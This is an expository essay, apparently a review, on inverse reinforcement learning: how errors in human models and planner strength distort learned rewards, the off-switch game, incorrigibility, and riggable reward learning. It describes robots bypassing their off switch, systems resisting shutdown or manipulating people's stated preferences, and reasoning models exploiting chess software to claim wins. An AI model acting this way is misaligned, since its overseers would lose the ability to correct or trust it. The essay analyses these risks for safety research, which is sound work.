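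The other experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observations at a time. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished training. The researchers also recorded ten people playing, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then tested human models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation in different proportions.

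In all of these tests, the reward error was smaller when the model error was smaller. With the human players, the estimate of the pad's position became more accurate as the model used a larger share of human play, and small errors in the model never produced a very inaccurate estimate.

This is evidence for the weak-learner argument, but the tests were easy. The learner had to infer only one number each time, and each human model in the last test was a mixture that already contained the right answer, so the models approached the truth along a straight line. Psychologists, however, usually improve a human model by correcting one bias and leaving the others, as in the café example, where correcting the customer's belief made the inferred value worse.

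The theorem is consistent with that example because D(θ*) measures how well the model predicts the person *given the true reward*. Before the correction, the two errors cancelled and the predictions for a drink worth 4 were exact. After it, the model predicted that the customer would go 90% of the time instead of 93%. Researchers who don't know the true reward can't measure D(θ*), so they can't tell whether a change to the model has made it more accurate by that measure.

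Hong and colleagues also bound D(θ*) for particular biases. When the model has the wrong discount factor, the bound is proportional to the size of the error, but the multiplier can be very large. For the grid experiments, with five actions, a maximum reward of 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the bound is 500. A model that gave a one-in-a-million probability to the action a person always takes would have a divergence of about 14, so a bound of 500 rules out almost nothing. The experimental results were far better than the bound guarantees.

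### What the standard human models tolerate

How close two rewards are numerically doesn't determine whether they lead to the same decisions or opposite ones, so Skalse and Abate compare rewards by the decisions they lead to. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they assume unlimited data and work out exactly which errors each standard model of human behavior can tolerate. They test whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

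| Human model | Right best policies | Right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the person takes every optimal action and no others | Not guaranteed even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If the only mistake is the value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | In some other cases, with no simple description | If the only mistake is the weight on randomness |

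The difference between the tests matters when the best option isn't available. Suppose a driver takes the best of four routes on 70% of trips and each of the others on 10%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best route, but it also infers that the other three are equally bad, each worse by ln 7 ≈ 1.95, even if one takes five minutes longer than the best and another takes an hour longer. Its estimates therefore can't help the driver choose among those three when the best route is closed.

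Skalse and Abate (2023) call the Boltzmann model robust to at least moderate misspecification and the optimal model highly sensitive in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a summary for a general audience. But none of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a mistake about how actions affect the world. This surprised them, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They presumed that a discount factor close to the right one would still give a reward similar to the true reward, and left the question for future work.

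### A nearly correct discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, returned to that question and proved that a similar reward is not guaranteed. They measured how far apart two rewards are with a distance d, which ignores differences that never affect decisions in the given environment, such as changes of scale and potential shaping. It is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. A small d also limits how much the person can lose if a system follows the wrong reward.

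Write f for the learner's human model and g for the way people really turn rewards into behaviour. The model f is *ε-robust to misspecification with g* when four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε. A learner that sees behaviour produced by the true reward R₂ and explains it by R₁ is then off by at most ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε, so the learner would also be accurate if its model were correct.
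3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. f and g are different.

Their theorem on discounting applies to any human model f_γ whose predictions don't change under potential shaping with discount factor γ, which includes all three standard models. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, however close they are, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5. This holds whichever of the two discount factors is used to define d, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next.

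Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and observes people deciding whether to move into a new flat. Suppose we also add three amounts to the reward: +90 for moving in, −10 for each later day in the flat, and −100 for moving out. At 0.9, the later days add up to −10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = −90, which cancels the +90. Moving out subtracts as much as staying for ever would. The extra amounts therefore don't change the model's predictions, so the learner can't infer whether they belong in the reward.

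If the person's real discount factor is 0.91, the amounts no longer cancel, and moving in is worth 90 − 10 × 0.91/0.09 ≈ −11. But the learner's data fit just as well if all three amounts are a hundred times larger, which makes moving in worth about −1,100. They also fit if the signs of those larger amounts are reversed, which makes it worth about +1,100. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor therefore allows the learner to choose a reward that makes moving in either very bad or very good.

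A mistake about the environment has the same effect. If the learner thinks a bus is on time half the time, a reward of +1,000 for a punctual bus and −1,000 for a late one averages to zero, so the learner can't rule that reward out from passengers' choices. If the bus is really on time 51% of the time, this reward adds 20 to the average value of every trip, and scaling up the reward increases that amount without limit.

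Skalse and Abate also prove that if the observed behaviour can contain errors of any kind, however small, no human model that changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a d below 1. For example, under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a driver who prefers route A by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of trips, and one who prefers route B by 0.01 takes A on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This matters little if the driver hardly cares about the route, but people also choose almost at random when a question is too hard for them, and someone who picks a pension fund that way may have a great deal at stake.

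These results hold for any model that meets the conditions, whether a neural network learns it from data or people write it by hand. They are worst-case results, though, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that a learner might still do well for most rewards, and that designers could avoid some bad cases by restricting which rewards the learner may consider.

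### One unknown number or thousands

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for not making clear when log-concavity holds. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they give the learner different amounts of freedom. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the designers had specified the whole reward except for one number, whereas in Skalse and Abate's main results the learner may assign any reward to any step.

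The same error of 0.01 in the discount factor does little harm when the learner has only one value to infer. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 5 today and a concert in ten days. If their discount factor is 0.9, the concert is worth 5/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 14.3 to them. A learner that assumes 0.89 infers 16.0. It cannot add huge amounts that cancel, because it can adjust only the value of the concert.

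The benefit of a better human model therefore depends on how much the designers already know about the reward. A preference for small or simple rewards would exclude the strange amounts in the flat example. But Skalse and Abate point out that any restriction must leave the true reward among the candidates, and nobody knows how simple human values are. A more capable learner can represent much richer rewards, which it needs to describe everything people care about. That also gives it more ways to turn a small error about people into a large error about their values, unless its designers find restrictions that scale with its capabilities.

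### When mistakes are informative

An irrational demonstrator can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, as Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in *Human irrationality* with the optimist beside the hole. Alice's procrastination can help in the same way. Suppose she is offered several jobs that she can only do today. She counts the effort of each as a loss of 1 and values each result at R, but the results arrive after different numbers of days. If Alice were perfectly patient and R were above 1, she would accept every offer, and the learner would learn only that R is above 1. A hyperbolic discounter values a result D days away at R/(1 + kD), where k measures how impatient she is. With k = 1, she accepts only if R is greater than 1 + D. If she accepts when the result is four days away and refuses when it is five days away, R must be between 5 and 6.

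The benefit depends on modeling the bias correctly. A learner that assumed k = 0.5 would conclude from the same choices that R was between 3 and 3.5. A learner that assumed she was patient could not explain why she accepted one offer and refused the next, and would have to treat one of the choices as noise.

Beginners can also be more informative than experts. Armstrong's expert pilot never accelerates by 2 or 3, so the flights don't show which is worse. A trainee might try both, then occasionally use 2 again but never 3. This would show the learner that 3 is worse, provided it understands how trainees learn from experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about demonstrators who become Boltzmann-rational is a version of this. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the learner treated partly trained pilots as experts, and its estimate of the landing pad's position got worse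 the less training the pilots had.

### What a stronger learner can correct

A learner with more data and computing power can correct many mistakes about a person's circumstances. It can find the stairs outside the restaurant on a map, and may learn from the customer's phone that they looked up the café's old opening hours. It can also use the bus company's records to estimate how often the bus is on time. Watching passengers on several lines with different delays would also help, since a reward of ±1,000 for punctuality would affect their choices on those lines.

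Mistakes about long plans should also become rarer. In an introduction to Steinhardt and Evans's post, Rohin Shah notes that a shortage of long records would not be a problem for a learner that had the person's entire policy. It could look up what the student would do if someone cancelled the exam. The student would carry on if they enjoyed boring exercises and stop if they were preparing for the exam.

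The discount factor is harder. The learner can estimate it from choices between sums of money at different dates, if it already knows what the money is worth to the person. But a close estimate is not enough unless something also limits the possible rewards. For a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the three amounts in the flat example cancel in every environment, so it can't tell from footage of people moving into other flats whether those amounts belong in the reward. The designers have to supply the limit, either directly or through the learner's starting assumptions.

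More inference power also doesn't let the learner identify which parts of a better model are biases. The equations for hyperbolic discounting fit Alice's delays equally well whether she fails to do what she really wants or wants something different each day. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem shows that no further observation can determine which is true.

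## What a more powerful agent does with mistaken values

Suppose some error in the learned reward remains despite all efforts to remove it. The harm it does depends on the system that acts on that reward. We can see how by holding the learned reward fixed and increasing only the system's planning power.

### Searching harder with inaccurate scores

A planner picks the holiday itinerary with the highest score from a list. Each score is the itinerary's true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the value and the error vary equally, an itinerary's true value is on average half its score. The best score out of 10 averages 2.18, so a planner that compares 10 itineraries picks one worth about 1.09 on average. The best score out of 1,000 averages 4.58, and that itinerary is worth about 2.29 on average.

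The stronger planner overestimates the value of its choice by 2.29 instead of 1.09, but the traveller still gets a better holiday. A mistaken reward doesn't always make extra planning power harmful, so defenders of the weak-learner argument can fairly ask for evidence that real errors are worse than these.

They could easily be worse. Suppose instead that 999 scores in 1,000 are exactly right and the remaining one has an error between 0 and 10,000.

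| Itineraries compared | True value of the choice, normal errors | True value of the choice, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A planner that compares 10 itineraries rarely encounters a badly wrong score. One that compares 10,000 encounters about ten and picks the itinerary with the highest of them, so its choice is about as good for the traveller as a random one. The rewards in the last column are more accurate than those in the middle column for nearly every itinerary, so a test on a few dozen itineraries would probably have favoured them.

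Errors like these resemble a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about such cases. If the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, more optimisation keeps helping. As the tail of the errors gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the true value falls without limit.

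Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any direction that the reward leaves unconstrained. Nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so they want a limit on how hard developers optimise such systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier works that discuss such limits. But the theorems cover particular families of distributions, and nobody has measured which family the errors in a model of human values belong to.

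Experiments have found the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models, the large model's score for those answers rose and then fell. More data and larger reward models reduced the problem, as the weak-learner argument predicts. A larger language model didn't over-optimise noticeably more than a smaller one.

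Pan and colleagues, quoted in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), found that more capable agents often earned a higher reward by the flawed measure and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a chess engine. When the models judged the engine too strong to beat fairly, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. None of these systems learned its reward by IRL, but a planner can exploit a wrong reward in the same ways wherever the reward came from.

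### What the reward leaves out

The rocket learner that had no feature for discomfort flew faster and made its passengers less comfortable. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when an omission like this does harm. Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the reward. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard.

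Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, the other two numbers start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. The system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, and when all four numbers reach 5, utility peaks at 20. But the system's reward is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero. Its reward and the designers' utility are now both about 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start. A planner too weak to get past the point where all four numbers equal 5 would have raised utility and looked like a success.

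In the general model, the state of the world s has several attributes, and utility U(s) increases with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits what is possible, and C also increases with each attribute, so resources are scarce. The system receives a reward that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one, and it pushes that reward as high as it will go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns the set

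{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, then optimising any such reward eventually brings utility below any level you choose, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The guarantee fails if the set isn't compact for some u. Loosely, compactness means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. The set is compact, for example, if costs and benefits add up separately across attributes, the cost of each attribute never becomes negligible, and the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero.

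These conditions are plausible for time, money and attention, but less plausible for things that don't compete with each other. If a planner can't gain anything by reducing the family's enjoyment of music, leaving music out of the reward does no damage.

A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that optimising a reward can produce severe misalignment if the reward gives even slight credit to a means as well as to the end it serves. Suppose someone works 1,000 days to pay for a trip worth 1,000 to them, an average of 1 per day. A learner sees them go to work every morning and infers that money in the bank is worth 50 a day. This is only a twentieth of the trip's value, but a planner that maximises the daily average will keep the money and never book the trip. IRL is prone to this mistake because people spend most of their time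 on means.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies. The system could hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its reward is a real gain. But it would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it. Alternatively, people could update the reward as the world changes. In the example, the designers would start with revenue and engagement, where a unit of resources does the most good, and intervene when all four numbers reach 5.

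Updating the reward helps only if the system doesn't waste resources. Otherwise it could destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted, and in the worst case the designers' best move is to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and it must not hinder their attempts to change its reward. A strong planner with a fixed reward has a reason to hinder them, because a new reward would lead it to score lower on the old one.

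### A robot with a reason to wait

Assistance games are the main reply to this problem, because the robot in them treats the person's reward function as uncertain. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell used the example of someone's morning routine to explain how these games differ from IRL. A robot that naively applied IRL to the routine would learn to wash its own face and drink coffee, while a robot in an assistance game would have the coffee ready while the person washed.

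*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. In general, with a rational person, it gains

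Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)},

which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot has no built-in respect for the switch. It waits because the person's decision tells it something about U, whereas a lightning strike that happened to cut the power would tell it nothing.

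The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the probability of +10 at 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If it is certain of +10, both are worth 10.

Real people also make mistakes. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, with p above one half, and q the probability that the person makes the wrong decision. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting 10p − 10q, so waiting is better only if

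q < 1 − p.

The robot defers to a person only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At p = 0.6 it defers to a person who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but at p = 0.99 it bypasses anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

This calculation uses the robot's own beliefs, so the result is the same whether or not its confidence is justified. Suppose the action is really worth −10, the robot is 99% sure it is worth +10, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot goes ahead and the person loses 10. If it had waited for the person's decision, the average loss would have been 0.5.

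Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot act, so π′ measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's value. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of learning from the person, and the second is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. More evidence about the person makes σ² smaller. A robot with greater inference power therefore has less incentive to defer, which is good if the evidence has led it to the right answer and bad if it hasn't.

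Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. A robot that is much less certain than its evidence warrants will keep handing back decisions it could have made well, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss is greater when the robot has more options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a robot that resists correction and one that is too inefficient to be useful.

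Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the person giving the orders is rational. When the person isn't rational, a robot that infers their preferences from the orders and sometimes disobeys serves them better than an obedient one. The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of how orders relate to preferences.

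### When the robot is sure and wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe action is worth 1. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and recommends an action. The system is programmed with the formula and infers θ from the recommendation, but in one system out of ten, an error has changed the minus sign to a plus.

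A faulty system thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the person recommends. If the person plays as well as possible, the expected result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. Adding a shutdown command that the system can ignore doesn't help, because a faulty system thinks obeying it would mean giving up as much as 54. More data about θ doesn't help either, because the faulty system can learn from the person that θ is 1 and become more confident that it should take the risk.

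If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown command, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system disobeys, which gives an expected result of 0.9. But the problem returns if the system can avoid the situation in which the command works. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes it shut itself down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing removes that incentive, but then even a small gain from using the button's components is enough to make the system take the button apart.

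Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more general objection that he called the *problem of fully updated deference*. Uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer only as long as it expects to learn something from people. Once it has learned everything it thinks they can teach it, it will act on its best estimate, even if it is still uncertain. People may want to switch it off because it has been drawing the wrong lessons from them, but it will treat their wish as evidence it has already taken into account.

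The off-switch example shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot still gives the action a 60% chance of being good. From studying its owner closely, it knows she will press the switch, and it has concluded that she would do so whatever the action was worth because she is afraid of robots. Waiting is now worth 0 and acting is worth 2, so the robot bypasses her. If it is right about her fear, this serves her interests as far as anyone can tell. But if she is pressing the switch because she has noticed something the robot has missed, misjudging her motive has led it to bypass the person who could have corrected its other errors.

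Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. A system with great inference power would have many such sources, and would run out of things to learn from people sooner than a weak system would.

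A robot doesn't even have to be nearly certain to become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. At one point, the first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second needs blocks both at the side and on top, in either order. A robot that uses IRL assumes that the person acts as if working alone. If the person wants the first shape and places a block at the side, the robot's belief in that shape rises from b to at most

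2b/(1 + b).

If b starts at 0.25, it rises only to 0.4. The robot still favours the second shape and completes it by putting its next block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot completes the same wrong shape by adding one at the side. A robot that starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape will build it whatever the person does, and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't raise that limit.

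### What the defenders answer

Carey cites earlier theorems by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors that address part of this objection. If the robot's beliefs about the person's reward are the right ones given its evidence, then departing from the person's orders never lowers the expected reward. On this view, a robot that ignores its owner after learning all it can from them need not be alarming, and the objection applies only to robots with bad priors or bad models. Carey accepts the theorems but points out that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has gone wrong, so it has to work even when the designers have made serious mistakes.

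A second answer is to give the system much broader uncertainty, including about whether its formula for the reward has the right sign, so that it never becomes confident for bad reasons. Carey replies that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so programmers will have to use shortcuts, which can also contain errors.

Hadfield-Menell largely agrees about the difficulty. He said on AXRP that adding assistance games to the AI of the time would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because inference methods couldn't track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need. He described assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis, and wanted heavy investment in estimating uncertainty about what people value. He is attributing the remedy's limits to weak inference, which is persuasive for uncertainty that designers know how to express but can't yet compute.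 But better inference won't raise the probability of a possibility that the system's prior rules out.

Milli and colleagues suggest checking the robot's model by having the robot obey for a fixed period and compare the person's orders with its predictions. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Carey describes a robot that would pass this check and still be dangerous. It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, records both under the same label, and always performs the bad one. It sees the person choose that label every time, so its predictions are perfect. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never do it. Steinhardt and Evans's example of the student preparing for an exam raised the same difficulty.

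Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have a more constructive reply to the blocks problem. Their robot assumes that the person knows it is watching and chooses moves it will interpret correctly. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the next block on top, because a block at the side might suggest the first shape. So if the person puts the block at the side, the robot infers that they want the first shape. They prove that, for a special class of games, a robot that reasons this way identifies the goal in one step, and the person can achieve any goal on the list, whatever the robot believed at first.

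That improves on ordinary IRL without requiring more data, but the person's actual goal must be on the list. Earlier researchers had also worried that this kind of robot is more sensitive to mistakes about whether people choose their moves to inform it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it at least responds more readily to what people do, so people have more control over the outcome. That is a good reason to prefer it in a block-building task where both players know the possible goals. Carey's faulty system, by contrast, interprets the person's signals correctly but applies the wrong formula to them.

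Carey proposes a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify and which works even when the reward, the prior and the list of actions are wrong. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible within assistance games, though he doesn't build one. His proposal gives up the most attractive feature of the off-switch game, that safe behaviour would follow from the robot's uncertainty without any special code.

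### Steering what it learns

So far, the system has changed the world but not the evidence about what people want. A system with influence can change that evidence too. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent gets more reward if it ends up with a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

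They describe a learning process by P(R|h), the probability it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy π can't change the average reward function it will end up with. That is,

Σ_h P(h|π) Σ_R P(R|h) R

is the same for every π, and remains so from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. A stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right reward depends only on the environment μ and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in:

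P(R|h) = Σ_μ P(R|μ) P(μ|h).

A process that doesn't meet this condition is *influenceable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

In their example, a child decides on a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and as a doctor 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child learns the same fact from either of them. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because neither parent is more likely to say "banker". But it is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent can determine the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

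An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent changes the rule.

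Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid. Money is one square north of the agent, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, it gives each career a probability of one half. They defined the correct career as the one the mother would name. They compared the ordinary agent with a *counterfactual* one, which pursues the career the mother would name if the agent followed a fixed default policy of walking straight to her.

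| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

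In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but walks over to her anyway because only her actual answer changes its reward. It ends up 0.4 worse off by either career's standard. In the second row, it avoids a question because it knows the answer would lower its reward. An agent can steer what it learns if it has some influence over the evidence and its reward depends on that evidence. It doesn't need to be a powerful planner, since these were tiny agents with 36 possible states. A more powerful planner has more ways to do this, and the researchers note that people are easy to trick and have many biases to exploit.

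Their remedy is to make the reward depend on something the agent can't affect. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it has an incentive to write the reward itself. Telling it to maximise what the person would have written if nobody had turned the agent on removes that incentive. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what the person would have written.

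Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one requires the designers to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. It is hard to combine this protection with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy for missing features, which was to let people keep changing the reward, because the system may be able to use any channel for correcting the reward to obtain the correction it prefers.

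### The dispute over whether the learner only learns

The 2020 definitions clarify an argument that Armstrong began in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), a post about both IRL and its cooperative version. He argued that these systems have an incentive to manipulate what they learn. If the system models people as perfectly rational and can predict and control their behaviour, it can force them to confirm that they want whatever is easiest to provide. He thought that adding terms for bias to the model wouldn't help, because the system would adjust those terms in its own favour.

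Christiano replied that he couldn't construct any Bayesian agent that would do this. In the usual approach, the system tries to discover a person's values, which affect what the person says and stay fixed whatever the system does. Such a system can't expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction, because its average belief after seeing the evidence must equal its belief before. If it knows that it has forced someone to say something, it treats the statement as uninformative, and if it doesn't know, it has no reason to force them. To get manipulation, Christiano said, the designers would have to make values depend on the system's actions or use a strange model that nobody had any reason to be interested in.

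A commenter called jessicata gave an example in which a system assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. A dose is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't, so its expected value is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the system doesn't give one. The system also assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, with or without a dose.

She then reconstructed the system Armstrong seemed to have in mind. It uses one model to infer values and a separate, more accurate model to predict behaviour. Suppose the second model predicts that anyone who has had a dose will say they like it. The first model would treat that statement as honest evidence and raise the probability that the person likes heroin to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. The system would then estimate the value of a dose at about +2.3, so it would give one. jessicata considered the design inconsistent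 with the literature, and Christiano asked why anyone would use two models when one would do.

Armstrong said that this wasn't what he meant, and that a single wrong assumption was enough. Suppose the system assumes that people are always rational, and correctly predicts that someone who has been forced to take heroin will ask for more. It can reconcile the assumption with the prediction by concluding that the person has always had a fixed preference for heroin if somebody forces it on them. The system has not changed its estimate of the person's values by acting, so by Christiano's standard it has only learned, but it still has a reason to force heroin on them.

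Christiano was right that a learner which treats values as fixed has no incentive to manipulate its own learning. In the terms of the 2020 paper, its learning process is uninfluenceable and therefore unriggable. But Armstrong's last example shows that a misspecified human model can still lead to the same manipulation. Christiano doubted that anyone would construct a correct model, and Armstrong said that most proposals for learning values don't even prevent the system from influencing those values.

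People's values also aren't completely fixed. The assistant that fills a family's fridge can give the children a lasting taste for whatever it buys. Machine learning researchers call this kind of effect *performativity*, and Maier and colleagues expect it to grow as AI systems become more influential. If the assistant goes by the children's tastes when it arrived, it can't gain anything by changing them, but it will keep buying baby food after they have outgrown it. If it goes by their current tastes, it has a reason to teach them to like whatever is cheapest to supply.

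## What systems built so far show

If IRL fails mainly because learners are weak, its failures should shrink as researchers give it more data, more computing power and richer reward functions. Some failures have shrunk in route planning. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used IRL to learn from 25 cab drivers in one city. In 2023, Barnes and colleagues applied the same family of methods to 110 million trips on a worldwide network of about 200 million road segments (*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*).

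### Routes for the whole world

Barnes and colleagues compared their learned reward with two simpler rules. One always picks the fastest route, and the other adds penalties that engineers had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route. Worldwide, the fastest-route rule was correct on 38.9% of car trips, the hand-tuned rule on 42.8% and the learned reward on 49.6%. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers could test only in nine cities, the learned reward was correct about 24% more often than the hand-tuned rule.

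Car trips in the same nine cities show where the improvement came from. The maximum-entropy model assumes that drivers weigh every possible route all the way to the destination. The researchers' algorithm assumes that drivers do this only for the next few steps and then follow the best route. It worked best with a limit of ten steps.

| Form of the reward function | Numbers to learn, worldwide | Correct with maximum entropy | Correct with the new algorithm |
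|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Separate number for every link | 360 million | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network and separate numbers | 360 million | 50.1% | 50.3% |

Changing the human model gained less than one percentage point, while using a richer reward function gained almost five. This supports the weak-learner argument, because much of the simpler learners' error came from reward functions that couldn't represent what matters on particular streets.

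But a reward can predict routes without describing what drivers value. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate that nobody ever closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the learner matched their behavior by adding a large bonus for that stretch. The two errors cancel, as with the café customer. If someone corrected the map without retraining the learner, the leftover bonus could send people down that road too often.

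The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. Some of them were presumably following the app's directions, so the data partly reflect what Google Maps already recommended. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences. They couldn't measure how many, because they judged success by whether the system's route matched the one the driver took.

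### Helping someone build a house

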